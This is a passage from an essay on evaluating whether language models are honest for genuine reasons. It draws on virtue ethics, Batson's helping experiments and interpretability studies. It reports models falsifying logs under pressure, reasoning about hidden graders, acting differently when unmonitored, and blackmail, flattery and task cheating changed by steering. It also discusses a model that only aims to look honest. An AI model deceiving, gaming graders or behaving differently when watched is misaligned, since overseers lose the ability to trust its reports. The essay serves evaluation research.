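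In their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real software. Outside testers face a further difficulty, because only the developer has recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used an older public collection of conversations instead, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for private data.

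A tester could also turn real conversations into minimal pairs by changing one detail in each before the new model replies. This would keep most of the realism and still show whether that detail affects the reply. The method would work best for testing everyday honesty, since hardly any real conversation contains a temptation like the treasurer's.

### Two models that act alike

A model that never suspected a test could still act well for a reason that has little to do with honesty. Suppose one model cares about being honest, while another aims only to appear honest. In every scenario the tester has written, someone could check the figures later, so both models admit their mistakes equally often. The tester could then record 10,000 admissions without gaining any evidence about which of the two models made them.

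A model that aims to be honest and one that aims merely to look honest behave differently only when those aims require different actions. Suppose each makes a mistake that nobody could ever discover, and the first would still admit it 95% of the time but the second only 20%. An admission is then 4.75 times as likely from the first model as from the second, and admissions in all of ten independent scenarios are nearly six million times as likely.

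Evaluation awareness can make this evidence much weaker. If the second model suspects a hidden grader in 90% of runs and admits the mistake in 95% of those runs, its overall admission rate is 87.5%. Ten admissions would then be only about 2.3 times as likely to come from the honest model.

In one test by OpenAI researchers, a model faces pressure to falsify a log that shows a value over the limit. Between the end of the problem-solving stage and release, o3's rate of misconduct in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to act well for good reasons or only learned to stop mentioning the grader.

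Aristotle would consider the difference between the two models decisive. He held that a just or temperate act shows virtue only if the person knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and lasting character. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies Aristotle's related distinction between continence and virtue to AI. Continent and virtuous people both do the right thing, so an observer who recorded only their acts could not distinguish them. The continent person acts against her inclinations, while the virtuous person's feelings and reasons agree with what she does.

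In 2004 the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar used virtue ethics to argue against situationism. She argued that the famous experiments looked for isolated tendencies to perform stereotyped acts, such as stopping to help, and ignored how people reason about what to do. In virtue ethics, character is a person's whole set of goals, values and beliefs, more or less well integrated, so she may act differently in situations that look alike to an experimenter. For example, a seminarian who hurried on because someone was depending on him was counted as unhelpful, although he may have been acting out of concern for that person.

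Graders can easily make the same mistake with models. A grader that counts disclosure as honest and silence as dishonest would mark a model down for refusing to tell an employer about a user's illness. The objection applies to scoring one kind of act without regard to the reasons for it. It does not rule out experiments on motive, since two motives that lead to the same act in one situation may lead to different acts in another.

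### Batson's experiments on helping

Daniel Batson, who had run the seminary experiment with Darley, used this idea to study why people help. Someone who sees a stranger suffer may want the suffering to stop for the stranger's sake, or may just want to stop feeling upset. Helping achieves both aims, but leaving achieves only the second, so Batson and his colleagues varied how easy it was to leave.

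In their first experiment, published in 1981, 44 women watched a recording that they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The researchers told half the women that they would see only the first two rounds of shocks, and the other half that they would have to watch them all. They also gave each woman a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made Elaine seem either very similar to her or very different. Batson expected similarity to increase sympathy. After the second round, Elaine explained that a childhood accident had made her especially afraid of shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

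| | Elaine seemed unlike the participant | Elaine seemed like the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% offered to swap | 91% offered to swap |
| Hard to leave | 64% offered to swap | 82% offered to swap |

There were 11 women in each group. When Elaine seemed different, making it easy to leave reduced the number who offered to help from seven to two. When she seemed similar, there was no such drop. The fall from seven to two could be chance, but Batson had predicted that women would rarely help only when Elaine seemed different and leaving was easy. In the other three groups, 26 of the 33 women offered to help.

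A second experiment changed how 48 women interpreted their feelings. Each took a placebo that the researchers described as a drug. Some were told it would make them uneasy, which should lead them to blame the drug for their distress and see the rest of their reaction as sympathy. Others were told it would make them feel warm and sensitive, which should lead them to credit the drug for their sympathy and see the rest as distress. When it was easy to leave, 83% of the women who saw their reaction as sympathy offered to swap places, against 33% of those who saw it as distress. When it was hard to leave, the figures were 58% and 75%.

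These results count against the view that everyone helps only to end an unpleasant experience. They don't rule out every selfish motive, because a woman might help to avoid the guilt she would feel if she left. Batson later gave participants a good excuse for not helping. That should be enough for someone who only wants to avoid guilt, but participants with strong sympathy still tended to help. Critics proposed further motives, and each had to be tested in its own experiment. As in the seminary study, the results describe groups rather than any particular woman.

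A tester could run a similar experiment on a single model. In the accounts example, she could vary whether anyone could ever discover the mistake and whether it would harm the user. A model that wants to look honest should admit mistakes more often when someone could discover them. A model that cares only about the user's welfare should admit harmful mistakes more often. If a model cares about honesty itself, neither detail should make much difference.

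It is difficult to get the model to believe the prompt. Batson's participants thought Elaine was real, but a model that reads "nobody will ever check this" may reasonably conclude that somebody will. The distinction is still worth testing, since researchers have found that some models act differently when they believe nobody is monitoring them. But a model that admits every mistake in all four conditions might have no aim beyond a trained habit of admitting mistakes.

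### Evidence from inside the model

If conduct leaves several explanations open, a tester with access to the weights can look at what happens inside the model. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use activations to calculate a trait score. They give the model one prompt that encourages a trait, one that discourages it and one that does neither, and record the average activations for each. The difference between the first two defines a direction. They then measure how far along it the neutral activations lie, as a fraction *c* between 0 and 1. An AI judge scores the replies to the encouraging and discouraging prompts from 0 to 100, and the neutral score is

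*s*(discouraged) + *c* × [*s*(encouraged) − *s*(discouraged)].

If the judge scores the two ends 10 and 90, and the neutral activations lie 70% of the way from the low end to the high end, the model scores 10 + 0.7 × 80, or 66. Ma and colleagues report that rewording the questions changes these scores much less than it changes questionnaire scores.

This addresses a weakness of questionnaires, but a lenient judge would still inflate the score. The direction comes from a model following instructions to display a trait or its opposite, so it may represent playing an agreeable character. A model's position along it may not predict how agreeably the model behaves in ordinary work.

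Intervening on a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it can show that they affect behaviour and not only that they correlate with it. Zare describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similar emotions had similar representations, and the same representations appeared in many contexts. When the researchers strengthened or weakened them, the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and cheating on tasks changed, so the representations help cause this behaviour.

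The same method could in principle test motives. Suppose researchers found a representation of "someone will grade this" that was active whenever the accounts assistant admitted a mistake. If suppressing it stopped the admissions, while the model still understood the accounts, that would be good evidence that the model admitted mistakes for the grader's sake. Suppressing the representation would serve the same purpose as letting Batson's participants leave the room, but researchers would not have to convince the model that no one would grade it.

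Researchers still need to check evidence from activations against conduct, because they use conduct to label the activation patterns. They call a pattern "honesty" after finding it in examples they have already classed as honest, but it may track politeness or the style of those examples instead. Zare adds that a model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, and that finding a feature labelled "honesty" does not show that it affects the model's decisions in the right way. A tester could identify the pattern in one set of scenarios, then check whether it predicts conduct in new ones that look quite different. If the "honesty" reading stayed high while the model lied to a customer, the tester should doubt the reading.

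### Whether conduct is enough

Zare accepts that language models have *functional* emotions, meaning internal states that influence behaviour roughly as emotions do, but denies that these give them character. On this view, character also requires stakes of the system's own, such as a battery whose loss would really stop it from acting. It requires a history that changes the system, as repeated encounters with danger can make someone brave, and a lasting sense of itself that ties this history to stable values. A model can write convincingly about shame in a conversation with no past, but it has no old lie of its own to be ashamed of, as a person might.

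If Zare is right, ordinary reruns can't test for character, because each run starts with no history. Testers would need to study systems that keep memories and check whether past events change their later choices even when the prompt doesn't mention those events. Zare concedes that the three conditions rest on argument and may be incomplete. The first is especially doubtful for honesty, since it is hard to see why a system would need a battery to care whether what it says is true.

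A behaviourist might reply that we can attribute a trait without knowing the motives behind the behaviour. Ward and colleagues define a model's traits by its behaviour alone, and Doris also began with conduct when he asked what would justify calling someone honest. If the babysitter in Doris's example would reliably keep the children safe, whether he is tired or rested, watched or alone, the parents have what they need, whatever his feelings. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter similarly recommends measuring a model's habits in particular contexts and suspending judgment about its values.

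The reply works only if the pattern of conduct includes situations that nobody has tested. Knowing a model's motives helps to predict what it will do in those situations, so the behaviourist has a practical reason to investigate them even if she thinks that character is nothing more than conduct. A model that cares about honesty and one that cares about its reputation could have identical records, but a tester who knew which was which would expect them to act differently the first time they could lie without being caught.

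If the two models would act alike in every possible situation, the behaviourist would say they have the same trait. Aristotle would deny that the second model was honest, and no experiment on conduct could settle the disagreement.
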